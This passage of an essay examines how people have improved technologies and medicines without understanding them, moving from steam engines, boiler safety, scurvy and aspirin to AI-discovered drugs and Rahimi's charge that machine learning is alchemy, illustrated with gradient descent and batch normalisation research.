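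François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon doubted the test of understanding. As they explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, it offered three answers, "Wheel 1", "Wheel 2" and "No difference", and the third was never correct. A student who assumed that all three would be correct equally often might pick it a third of the time and lose marks. This would have lowered scores all along the chain, so it does not by itself explain why they stayed flat, but it could have hidden a modest rise. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. Both rose again in a second experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022).

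A third group ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, again found that wheels got faster along the chain. Scores on the ten pairs rose slightly but were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. The theories people wrote improved over the first four generations, and better theories did go with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked people who had practised building wheels to compare pictures of them.

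The safest conclusion is that people can improve a device they only partly understand, and that they usually learn something about it as they do. The Cornish engineers fit this description. Derex and his colleagues also noticed that the students mostly tried sensible arrangements of the weights from the beginning, rather than searching blindly.

### What Carnot's limit added

Carnot's main result is a ceiling on the efficiency of any engine that runs on heat. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. Suppose someone had a better engine that worked between the same two temperatures. It could drive the ideal one backwards, return all the heat it had used, and still have work left over. That would be perpetual motion, so no better engine can exist. Clausius had to repair the argument, because an engine does use up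 some heat, but the conclusion survived. In its later form the limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

with both temperatures in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.

An engine with steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K) has a maximum efficiency of 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent. Raising the steam to 200 °C (473 K) increases the maximum to about 36 per cent. Cooling the condenser helps much less, because it can't get colder than the river water that cools it. Even with the condenser at 10 °C, the first engine's maximum would be about 24 per cent.

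Cornish engineers had already been moving in the right direction, since steam at higher pressure is hotter. With the formula, engineers could also calculate how much improvement was still possible. A Cornish boiler might have run at about 140 °C, for which the ceiling is about 27 per cent, while the engines achieved 9. Efficiency had therefore levelled off in the 1840s far below this ceiling, and Palmer's limit had been wrong. The formula contains only temperatures, so engineers could see that replacing steam with alcohol vapour or hot air would not raise the ceiling. Trial and error might have taken decades of failed engines to suggest this, and could never have proved it.

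An engineer cannot build an engine from the formula alone. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from the theory rather than from the best existing engine, and set out to build one that followed Carnot's ideal closely. He had to give up much of his original scheme to get it running, but his engine of 1897 reached about 26 per cent efficiency, far better than the steam engines of the day.

### Boiler explosions

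Hotter steam is more dangerous because its pressure is higher. At 200 °C, its pressure is about 15 times that of the atmosphere, and a boiler that bursts at that pressure can destroy a ship. According to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, a book on the American steamboat law of 1838, steamboat explosions had killed more than two thousand Americans by that year.

In 1824 Congress discussed a resolution on banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. According to *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, the resolution died with little time left in the session and almost no information available about engines and boilers. That same year, a group of mechanics and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute, which investigated boiler explosions from 1830 to 1837. The Treasury paid for experiments, making this the first technical investigation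 that the federal government had funded. The institute published its first report on the experiments in 1836.

The Institute's committee built a small boiler with glass windows to test two of the many theories about why boilers exploded. One was that water touching red-hot iron broke down into hydrogen, which then blew up, but the committee found no sign of hydrogen. The other was that water sprayed into overheated steam turned to steam so suddenly that the boiler burst, but when the committee tried this, the pressure fell. The committee also burst some boilers by raising the pressure slowly, and they exploded violently, though many engineers had believed that they would only tear open. It found that the taps crews used to check the water level were unreliable, and it measured how the strength of boiler iron changed with heat.

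None of this was thermodynamics, which hardly existed yet. The theory that mattered most for safety was a much simpler one about the strength of a round vessel:

tension in the plate = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × thickness)

Doubling the pressure doubles the tension in a boiler's wall, and so does doubling the diameter. Engineers who know how strong the iron is can therefore estimate when a boiler will burst even if nobody has built one like it. They also have to allow for rivets, rust and overheated plates, which is why the experiments were necessary. This supports the claim that safety in new conditions needs theory, but the theory needed was of how boilers fail, not of how engines turn heat into work.

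There is also evidence that people made boilers safer without much theory of either kind. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and traffic on American rivers, found that safety per mile travelled improved steadily from the beginning. The law of 1838 did not cut explosions dramatically, but a stricter one in 1852 did at first. The study also suggests that the government may have done more good by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating.

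Still, trial and error works less well for preventing explosions than for saving coal. Cornish engineers got a new fuel-efficiency figure for every engine each month, but a captain might run his boiler at too high a pressure for years and see nothing wrong until it burst. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, a paper on how groups improve their techniques, notes that gradual improvement works well when people see accurate results at once, but is slower when results are noisy or delayed.

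People who have only a recipe also struggle when conditions change, as Homberg did with his Bologna stones in Paris. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* reports a similar result from an experiment with an imaginary fishing task. People passed messages down a chain about which bait to use or which fish to aim for. When conditions stayed the same, they mostly passed on the bait, and the chains did better over time. When conditions changed, many still recommended a bait, which probably misled the people after them, and the chains did not improve.

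Boilers kept exploding even after engineers knew how they failed. *Boiler Explosions*, a collection of old articles on the website Heating Help, includes one from 1872 that refutes a theory, still current then, that electricity caused the explosions. In 1897, nearly fifty years after Clausius's paper, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States. There were far more boilers by then, but engineers had long been able to calculate how much pressure a sound one could withstand. Preventing explosions also required someone to check that each boiler was sound and that its crew kept the pressure down.

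## Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have often prescribed remedies they could not explain, and some of those remedies have saved many lives. The history of scurvy shows how well such a remedy can work, and how people can lose it. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the human body needs but cannot make. The gums swell and turn purple, the teeth loosen, and without treatment the patient dies. Symptoms take months without the vitamin to appear, so the disease mostly struck people far from fresh food.

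### Lind's trial

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on the British warship *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as he could manage. He put them in the same part of the ship, gave them the same basic diet and tried each of six treatments on two men. *Of the prevention of the scurvy*, a chapter of his 1753 treatise, lists the treatments as cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, and two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other recovered well enough to nurse the rest. The cider drinkers improved a little over the fortnight, and the others hardly improved at all.

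Two men are a very small sample, and historians are not certain that the trial happened as Lind described it. The James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical testing, says that 80 of the ship's 350 sailors got scurvy on a ten-week cruise. But *Putrid gums and 'Dead Men's Cloaths'* (Sutton, 2003) found that the ship's roll recorded almost no sickness until the ship returned to Plymouth. Earlier writers had already recommended oranges and lemons, and Lind had read some of them. Hughes therefore argues, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, that Lind's real contribution was to compare similar patients under the same conditions.

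Lind never stated plainly that citrus juice cures scurvy, though later readers drew that conclusion for him, as Milne (2012) points out in *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve?*. Milne thinks Lind was reluctant to recommend treatments he could not explain. According to *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002), Lind thought of scurvy as a disease of faulty digestion, so his result puzzled him more than it would puzzle us. He also tried to make the juice easier to carry by boiling it down to a syrup, which later tests showed to contain practically no vitamin C. He would have known that heat was a problem if he had understood why the juice worked, but he could also have found out by testing the syrup on two more sailors.

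Other physicians were no quicker to accept lemons as a remedy for scurvy. Lloyd (1963), in *The Conquest of Scurvy*, blames their attachment to theories about the body's humours and the dangers of sea air, which made the remedy seem too simple.

### How the Navy lost the cure

The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795, after long lobbying by the physician Gilbert Blane and others. Harriette Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* reports that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two between 1806 and 1810.

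In about 1860, the Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Maciej Cegłowski gives several reasons in an essay on his website, Idle Words (2010). The limes came from British plantations, people used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for both fruits, and many believed that the acid in the juice prevented scurvy. Limes are more acidic, so by that theory they should have worked better.

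Fresh lime juice is about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice is useless, as Chick, Hume and colleagues (1918) found in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*. The Navy's juice had also stood in open tanks and run through copper pipes, and both air and copper help to destroy vitamin C. The juice kept its good record, and hardly anyone noticed its weakness, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors reached fresh food before they could fall ill. As late as May 1900, *The Lime-Juice Ration*, a medical journal article, called the value of such remedies "an article of medical faith".

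Polar explorers still went without fresh food for long enough to get scurvy if their juice didn't prevent it. George Nares took two ships towards the North Pole in 1875 with plenty of lime juice, and his men suffered badly from scurvy by the end of the first winter. The crew of an earlier Arctic ship, the *Investigator*, had set out with lemon juice in 1850 and stayed almost free of scurvy for two years. An Admiralty commission investigated Nares's failure but reached no satisfactory conclusion. According to Chick, another forty years passed before a researcher went through the Admiralty's records and noticed that the juice had changed from lemon to lime.

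An expedition to the Russian Arctic in the 1890s added to the confusion about scurvy. The men on land ate fresh bear meat, took no lime juice and stayed well, while the ship's crew ate tinned and salted meat, took lime juice every day and got scurvy. Two of the crew died. Some doctors concluded that tainted meat caused the disease. Their theory correctly predicted that fresh meat would prevent scurvy, but fresh meat works because it contains vitamin C.

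Robert Falcon Scott planned the food for his Antarctic expedition of 1901–04 with this theory in mind. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) describes how an inspector rejected 165 of the 450 cases of tins from the main supplier. The expedition's two doctors then examined every tin again before the cook served it, sniffing the meat and tasting the milk. Scurvy still broke out in 1902. One doctor blamed the meat and the other suspected damp, so Scott served fresh seal and had his men scrub, disinfect and air the ship. The men recovered, but Scott had been less careful than Homberg was with his mortars two centuries earlier. He had changed everything at once, so nobody could be sure what had cured them.

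Scott no longer trusted preserved meat for his long sledge journey, so his men boiled seal meat repeatedly to make it lighter, which destroyed its vitamin C, according to Idle Words. All three men on the journey developed scurvy. Chick had little doubt that Scott and his companions also had scurvy when they died on the way back from the South Pole in 1912, though the evidence is circumstantial.

A correct theory would have helped most in 1860, when the Navy switched from lemons to limes. The Navy believed that the juice worked because of its acid, and that theory favored limes, the wrong fruit. If officials had known that the juice depended on a fragile ingredient, even one they couldn't identify, they would have had a reason to compare the strength of the two fruits and to keep the juice away from air and copper. They could also have discovered the problem without a theory by repeating Lind's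 trial with lime juice, but by then they had few patients and no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

### Guinea pigs and vitamin C

The explanation came from research on a different disease. Norway's government was worried about "ship beriberi", an illness among its sailors, and asked the hygiene professor Axel Holst to investigate. In 1907 Holst and Frolich reported in *Experimental Studies Relating to Ship-Beri-Beri and Scurvy* that guinea pigs fed only bread and grain fell ill, usually after three or four weeks. Their teeth loosened and they bled internally, much as people with scurvy do. Fresh cabbage or fruit juice prevented the disease and cured it. The choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs are among the few animals that cannot make vitamin C.

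Doctors did not accept the explanation at once. Funk (1912), in *The Etiology of the Deficiency Diseases*, complained that people had long mistaken these diseases for poisoning or infection, and that many still did. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, dates general acceptance to about 1920, though some people remained unconvinced until chemists isolated the vitamin in 1932.

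But long before that, researchers could feed guinea pigs different foods in different amounts and find the smallest dose that prevented scurvy. Chick and her colleagues used this method in 1918 to show that lime juice gave weak protection, without knowing what the missing substance was. Holst's laboratory and then Chick's also found that dried peas, beans and lentils, which do nothing against scurvy, become effective once they sprout. Dried beans are easy for an army to carry, and during the First World War doctors in Serbia cured mild scurvy with sprouted ones. The same understanding helped protect babies. Parents had been heating cow's milk to kill germs, which also destroyed much of its vitamin C, and orange juice made up for the loss.

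### Aspirin, from 1899 to 1995

People benefited from aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made a pure form of the drug in 1897, and Bayer began selling it in 1899. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, dates the explanation to 1995, while others date it to 1971 because they are counting a different discovery.

In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane ground up guinea-pig lungs and added a fatty acid that the tissue turns into prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. The more aspirin he added, the less prostaglandin the tissue made, so he had found the process that aspirin suppresses. In 1995 Patrick Loll, Daniel Picot and Michael Garavito published the structure of the enzyme that converts the fatty acid, after treating it with a close relative of aspirin. They could see that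 the drug leaves a small group of atoms in the channel the fatty acid has to pass through. Vane's result explains enough for most doctors, but the later one is more useful to a chemist designing a new drug.

People took aspirin for more than seventy years without knowing how it worked, but they never lost it the way the Royal Navy lost its cure for scurvy. Factories made the same molecule every time, whereas the strength of a cask of juice depended on the fruit and the pipes it passed through. A person with a headache also knows within hours whether a tablet has helped, while sailors on short voyages couldn't tell whether their juice prevented scurvy.

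Understanding how aspirin works still helped establish a new use for it. In the 1970s, biochemists worked out that aspirin also stops blood platelets from making a substance that helps them clump together. Lawrence Craven, a Californian doctor, had been giving aspirin to prevent heart attacks since the 1940s, but he had no mechanism and no control group, and few people listened. Once researchers knew about the effect on platelets, large trials seemed worth paying for. One, published in 1988, enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 9.4 per cent of those given aspirin had died of heart attacks, strokes or related causes, compared with 11.8 per cent of those given a dummy pill.

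Many drugs in use today still have no known mechanism, as was true of aspirin before 1971. The leaflet for modafinil, which keeps people awake, says that its mechanism is unknown. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, 2012) reported that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism. The figures are old, and the boundary between known and unknown mechanisms is vague. For instance, pharmacologists know which protein the common antidepressants block but disagree about why blocking it would improve mood.

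### What a randomised trial can establish

Regulators approve such drugs because a randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how. The best-known early example is the British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948, when nobody knew how the drug killed bacteria. The organisers used random numbers to assign 55 patients to streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone. After six months, four patients in the first group had died, compared with fourteen in the second.

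What the doctors wanted to know was

average effect = average outcome with the drug − average outcome without it

for the same patients. They could never observe both outcomes in one person. But since only chance had decided who got the drug, the two groups should have been alike on average in everything else, including things nobody had thought to measure. The second group could therefore stand in for what would have happened to the first without treatment. Luck might still have produced the gap in deaths, and the organisers calculated that it would do so less than one time in a hundred. Lind had tried to match his patients by eye, which works only for differences a surgeon can see.

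The trial's result covers only the people in it and the period in which they were followed. The bacteria became resistant in most of the patients given streptomycin. After five years most of the drug's early advantage had gone, and 32 of the 55 patients given it had died, compared with 35 of the 52 in the control group.

Doctors cannot assume that a drug that is safe for most people is safe for everyone. Around 1980 American researchers noticed that children with Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the liver and brain, had often taken aspirin for flu or chickenpox. Parents stopped giving children aspirin for these illnesses, and reported American cases of Reye's syndrome fell from 555 in 1979–80 to no more than 36 a year from 1987. By 1980 aspirin had been on sale for eighty years and its mechanism had been public for nine, but neither had led anyone to expect the link with Reye's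 syndrome.

Trials can miss rare harms because they include too few people. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is more than about 3/*n*. So a trial in which 3,000 people take a drug without harm cannot rule out a risk of one in a thousand. If a million people then take the drug, a thousand of them could be harmed.

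Understanding how drugs act in the body helps most in predicting what happens when people combine them. The hay fever drug terfenadine went on sale in the United States in 1985, and some people who took it with a common antibiotic or antifungal drug developed dangerous heart rhythms. The antibiotic and the antifungal block the liver enzyme that breaks terfenadine down, so it builds up in the blood. Once pharmacologists understood this, they could predict the same danger with any other drug that blocks the enzyme, even if nobody had yet taken it with terfenadine.

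But a drug designed from a known mechanism can still do harm. By the 1990s biochemists knew that aspirin blocks two forms of an enzyme, one of which protects the stomach. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, on sale from 1999, spared that form and did cause fewer serious stomach problems. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The difference appeared only after eighteen months. The same theory had led the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald to suggest in 1999 that blocking one form alone might make blood more likely to clot, but it took a long trial to find out how serious the risk was.

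### Intellectual debt

Zittrain does not object to aspirin, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain how it works. He worries about how many unexplained answers there will be once machine learning produces them in every field, and about what happens when people build some of them into others. For these reasons he describes relying on unexplained answers as a debt that compounds.

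His first example is drugs. As unexplained medicines multiply, he argues, the number of tests needed to find bad interactions must grow exponentially. This is true if every possible combination has to be tested. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs but more than a million combinations of two or more. Doctors mostly worry about pairs and a few common mixtures, so the number of tests needed in practice grows more slowly than he suggests, though still faster than the number of drugs.

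His second example is a used biology book that was on sale on Amazon in 2011 for more than $1.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's software set its price each day at 99.83 per cent of a rival's price, while the rival's software set its price at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's. The product of these two ratios is about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a $35 book passes $1 million in about six weeks.

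Zittrain acknowledges that neither seller's rule was opaque, so the example shows that simple, well-understood parts can go wrong together and supports his worry about opaque parts only indirectly. Eisen could work out both rules from a few days of prices and predict what would happen next. If two neural networks had set the prices, he might have seen only that they were absurd. When AI systems learn from data that other AI systems have produced, an error in one can spread to the others without anybody knowing where it began.

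Zittrain also fears that relying on unexplained answers will make people less able to explain them later. A company that profits from an answer has little reason to fund research into why it works, and may keep the answer and the data secret from academics who would like to explain it. He proposes a public record of where people are relying on unexplained answers, with data and algorithms deposited where researchers can study them.

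The word "debt" can mislead, because it suggests that relying on something unexplained always causes harm later. Most people who took aspirin before 1971 were not harmed by not knowing how it worked. The Navy was harmed, after it built an unexplained remedy into its supply contracts and its plans for long voyages and then replaced lemons with limes. A record of the kind Zittrain wants, with a note that the evidence was for lemons, might have helped.

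### London's case for testing

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). The paper addresses the general worry rather than Zittrain's version of it, which first appeared some months later in The New Yorker.

London thinks that people who insist on explanations wrongly assume doctors work out treatments from the known causes of a disease. Doctors gave aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still give lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure how it works. Theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, and treatments based on them may be useless or harmful. Careful testing is therefore a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation. London argues that a hospital may harm its patients if it insists on an explainable system when an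 opaque one is more accurate.

The history of medicine strongly supports London. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The reasoning was easy to follow, and the drugs did suppress them. When researchers later tested two of these drugs in a randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died over an average of about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a dummy pill. Lind's case also supports London, if Milne is right that Lind held back from recommending a cure because he could not explain it.

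One counterexample is a system that learned to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the system to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. Caruana's team found the error because this version of the system used rules that people could read.

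London answers that hospitals should use such a system only for the particular task on which someone has tested its accuracy, and predicting deaths under normal care is a different task from choosing who needs care. This restriction is sensible, and a trial that compared patients whose doctors used the system with patients whose doctors did not could have exposed the danger. But London's answer depends heavily on people keeping to the tested task, and they can leave it without noticing. The Navy's officers thought they were still using the remedy that had passed the test. People need a little theory to recognize which changes would take them outside the tested task.

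### Drugs found with AI

The antibiotic in Kissinger's *The Age of AI* is halicin, which Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in 2020 in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*.

The researchers measured how well 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing and trained a neural network on the results. They then used it to rank about 6,000 known compounds and tested the top 99, of which 51 worked. One of these was halicin, once a candidate for treating diabetes, which had a structure quite unlike those of existing antibiotics.

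Nobody could say exactly why the network had picked halicin. But experiments in the same paper suggest that the drug disrupts the difference in acidity across the cell membrane, which bacteria use as a source of energy. Biologists quickly explained a good deal about halicin with ordinary laboratory methods, although Kissinger and his co-authors treated it as a discovery beyond human understanding.

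By 2025 researchers were using AI to design molecules as well as choose them. Aarti Krishnan and colleagues, also at MIT, generated millions of candidates and made a few of them. One worked against gonorrhoea in mice, apparently by interfering with a protein that helps build the bacterium's outer membrane.

Rentosertib has gone further and been tested in patients. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein it acts on and to design the molecule. In a randomised trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but the groups were tiny. Only 54 people took the drug at any dose,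 so by the arithmetic above, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in fifty.

AI helped to explain how the antibiotic enterololin works. Stokes, by then at McMaster University in Canada, and his colleagues found the drug in 2025 by testing more than 10,000 compounds in the laboratory. It kills *E. coli* and its relatives but spares most other gut bacteria. The team then used DiffDock, an MIT program that predicts where a small molecule will attach to a protein. DiffDock predicted that enterololin binds to a group of proteins that carry fatty molecules towards the bacterium's outer membrane.

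The team then tried to prove the prediction wrong. They grew bacteria that could resist the drug and found that most of the mutations were in the genes for those same proteins. They also looked at which genes the bacteria switched on in response to the drug, and at the effect of reducing the supply of the proteins. The results agreed with the prediction. Stokes estimated that the work took six months and $60,000, whereas such studies can take two years and cost about $2 million.

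DiffDock is a neural network, and nobody can fully trace how it arrives at an answer. That mattered little in this case because biologists could check its answer, which was a claim about particular proteins. They don't yet know whether enterololin will cure people. They have tested it only in the laboratory and in mice, and they gave the mice a second compound that helps it get into the bacteria.

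## Machine learning as alchemy: Rahimi's charge and what followed

In machine learning, programmers give a program examples and let it adjust itself to fit them, instead of writing out the rules it should follow. Most of the field now uses neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple calculations. The settings of those calculations, called weights, start out random, and a training program changes them gradually to improve the network's answers. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. The alchemy comparison is harder to dismiss in machine learning than elsewhere because researchers in the field have applied it to their own work.

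The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already used the word in a 1965 report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He thought that AI researchers had mistaken a few early successes for progress towards human intelligence, as alchemists had thought themselves close to making gold. Dreyfus complained that the methods would never work, whereas the later complaint is that they work and nobody can explain why.

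### The 2017 talk

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted a prize at NIPS, machine learning's leading conference, for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley. They used the acceptance talk, which Rahimi delivered, to say that the field had become alchemy.

Rahimi saw some value in alchemy. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021), a book on the philosophy of AI, quotes him crediting alchemists with metallurgy, medicines, textile dyes and modern glassmaking. But alchemists also believed in treating disease with leeches and turning base metals into gold, and people had to abandon most of their theories before modern physics and chemistry could begin. Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service, but he objected to it in systems that "govern health care and our participation in civil debate".

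Many listeners thought he was asking for more theorems, so a few days later he and Recht clarified in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run simple, controlled experiments, as a physicist would, instead of trying things until a score went up. They did not want anyone to invent less, but they considered "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

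This is a modest demand, because it can be met without a correct theory. Homberg did so in the 1690s when he ground his Bologna stones in five different mortars.

### Why training can stall

Rahimi spent much of the talk on gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. The training program measures the network's total error, called the loss, and works out which small change to each weight would reduce it fastest. It makes those changes and repeats, perhaps millions of times. People often compare this to a walker in fog who always steps downhill.

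This can go wrong even in a very simple landscape. Suppose there are only two weights, and the loss is a valley that curves steeply in one direction and hardly at all in the other. For each direction,

distance from the best value after *t* steps = starting distance × (1 − step size × curvature)ᵗ

Let the curvatures be 1 and 0.00001, and the step size 1. In the steep direction the bracket is zero, so one step covers the whole distance. In the flat direction it is 0.99999, so 99 per cent of the distance remains after 1,000 steps, and covering 90 per cent of it takes about 230,000. Raising the step size to just below 2 only halves that number, to about 115,000, and above 2 the walker overshoots in the steep direction by more each time. An engineer who watched only the loss would see it drop sharply and then almost stop, and might conclude that training had finished.

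Those numbers are only an illustration. The condition number measures how unequal the directions are, and in the illustration it is the ratio of the two curvatures, 100,000. Rahimi and Recht's own example was a two-layer network with a condition number of 10²⁰. When a colleague told them that seemed high, they tried again with 10⁵, got similar behaviour and published the code.

They also had to correct another example. Rahimi had shown three cases in which a tiny change to the software ruined or transformed a training run. In one, a new rounding procedure had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero many times. *An Addendum to Alchemy* concedes that this was an ordinary bug. They stood by the other two, in which changing the order in which the computer added up numbers was enough to send gradient descent to a very different result.

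Their most interesting observation was that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. Gradient descent's good record is therefore partly due to people discarding the designs it could not train. If somebody then substitutes a faster training method, the network may fit its training examples sooner but do worse on new ones. Someone who changes the training method, or any other part of the system, may find that other parts depended on it.

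### LeCun's answer from history

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineers have almost always built things before anybody had a theory of them, and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. His explanation was that theorists prefer simple problems and will not take up a complicated one until it has practical importance.

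LeCun's best evidence came from his own field. For more than ten years, most machine-learning researchers ignored neural networks, even though they often worked well, because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed. The researchers preferred methods they could prove theorems about. LeCun compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

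The historical list is weaker than it looks. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built one. Radio came before information theory but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and Heinrich Hertz had been looking for the waves that Maxwell predicted. The steam engine also drew on some knowledge of air pressure. In most of these cases, inventors had one useful theory and lacked another. The list also contains only successes. It leaves out practices such as bloodletting and gold-making, which also lacked a sound theory and which no later theory vindicated.

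LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than their language suggests. LeCun defended people's freedom to invent and use methods they cannot explain, which Rahimi had not attacked. Rahimi worried about hospitals relying on those methods, and LeCun did not address that concern in his reply. LeCun's story about neural networks is a good reason not to abandon an unexplained method, but it does not help a hospital decide how much testing to demand.

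### What an output means

Cappelen and Dever think Rahimi was right for another reason. They argue that the people who build these systems have no explanation of what the outputs mean, or why they should mean anything.

They imagine a bank that refuses a customer called Lucie a mortgage because its neural network, SmartCredit, gave her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number a judgement of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her about 150,000 connections between artificial neurons and the 100,000 numbers that describe her, and none of it helps. The bank also explains that it trained the network to imitate scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases.

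The book includes a sceptical engineer, Alfred, who thinks this is an unnecessary fuss about imprecise language. He says that the number means nothing in itself, and that the bank takes it seriously because reliable software produced it. Cappelen and Dever admit that they have not refuted him, though they think his view is incomplete.

Alfred's answer doesn't address what the software is reliable at, and this matters in practice. SmartCredit was trained to predict what a human assessor would have said, but the bank wants to know whether Lucie will repay. If the old assessors were unfair to people from her neighbourhood, SmartCredit could pass every test against their scores and still be wrong about her. The pneumonia system that rated asthma patients as low-risk had the same fault. Noticing it doesn't require a philosophical theory of meaning, but it does require asking what the software's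 output stands for, which Alfred considers a waste of time.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation was Rahimi's main example of a widely used technique that nobody understood. It is a good test of his charge because researchers have had more than a decade to explain it.

A training program works through its examples in small groups called batches. Each unit in a layer produces one number per example. Batch normalisation rescales those numbers before they go further:

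new value = γ × (old value − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation + β

If four examples give a unit the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the rescaled values are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The training program also learns γ and β, which can stretch or shift the values again if that helps.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the technique in *Batch Normalization* and showed that it let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Whenever the early layers change, the later layers receive different inputs and so must keep adjusting. They called this internal covariate shift, and thought batch normalisation helped by holding the inputs steady.

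The explanation was plausible and easy to teach. Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested it in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by training networks to classify small photographs, some with batch normalisation and some without. The inputs to the layers were about equally steady in both. The team then added random noise after each batch normalisation layer, using noise whose average and spread changed at every step. This made the inputs less steady than in networks without normalisation, but the noisy networks still trained almost as well as the other normalised networks and much better than those without normalisation. The same amount of noise stopped a network without normalisation from training.

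Because steadiness may have been the wrong thing to measure, the team tried a second definition of the shift, based on how much a layer's next correction changes after the earlier layers have been corrected. By this measure, too, batch normalisation often made the shift worse.

This is the sort of experiment Rahimi and Recht had asked for. It needed no new mathematics, and it seriously weakened an explanation that most of the field had accepted.

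Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalisation makes the loss landscape smoother, so the downhill direction at one point remains a good guide some way further on and the program can safely take larger steps. Early in training, the downhill direction was up to about a hundred times more predictable with batch normalisation than without. Three other ways of rescaling the values also smoothed the landscape, and networks trained about as well with them, even though the inputs shifted more than in plain networks. The evidence for smoothness is good but less direct than the evidence against the old explanation, because the team deliberately changed how steady the inputs were but did not change smoothness by itself.

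Researchers have since found faults in parts of the new account. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) disproved a theorem in the 2018 paper which stated that batch normalisation gives training a better starting point. The counterexample, which has one artificial neuron and three data points, shows that the advantage is not guaranteed, a weaker claim than the title makes. It does not affect the noise experiment.

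Mathematical results also no longer support the simple claim that normalisation makes everything smoother. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalisation can make the loss less sharp by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of normalisation layers. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, a network with batch normalisation becomes exponentially more sensitive to both its weights and its inputs as it gets deeper, even if no layer looks unstable by itself. The two results need not conflict, because the papers study different networks and different worst cases.

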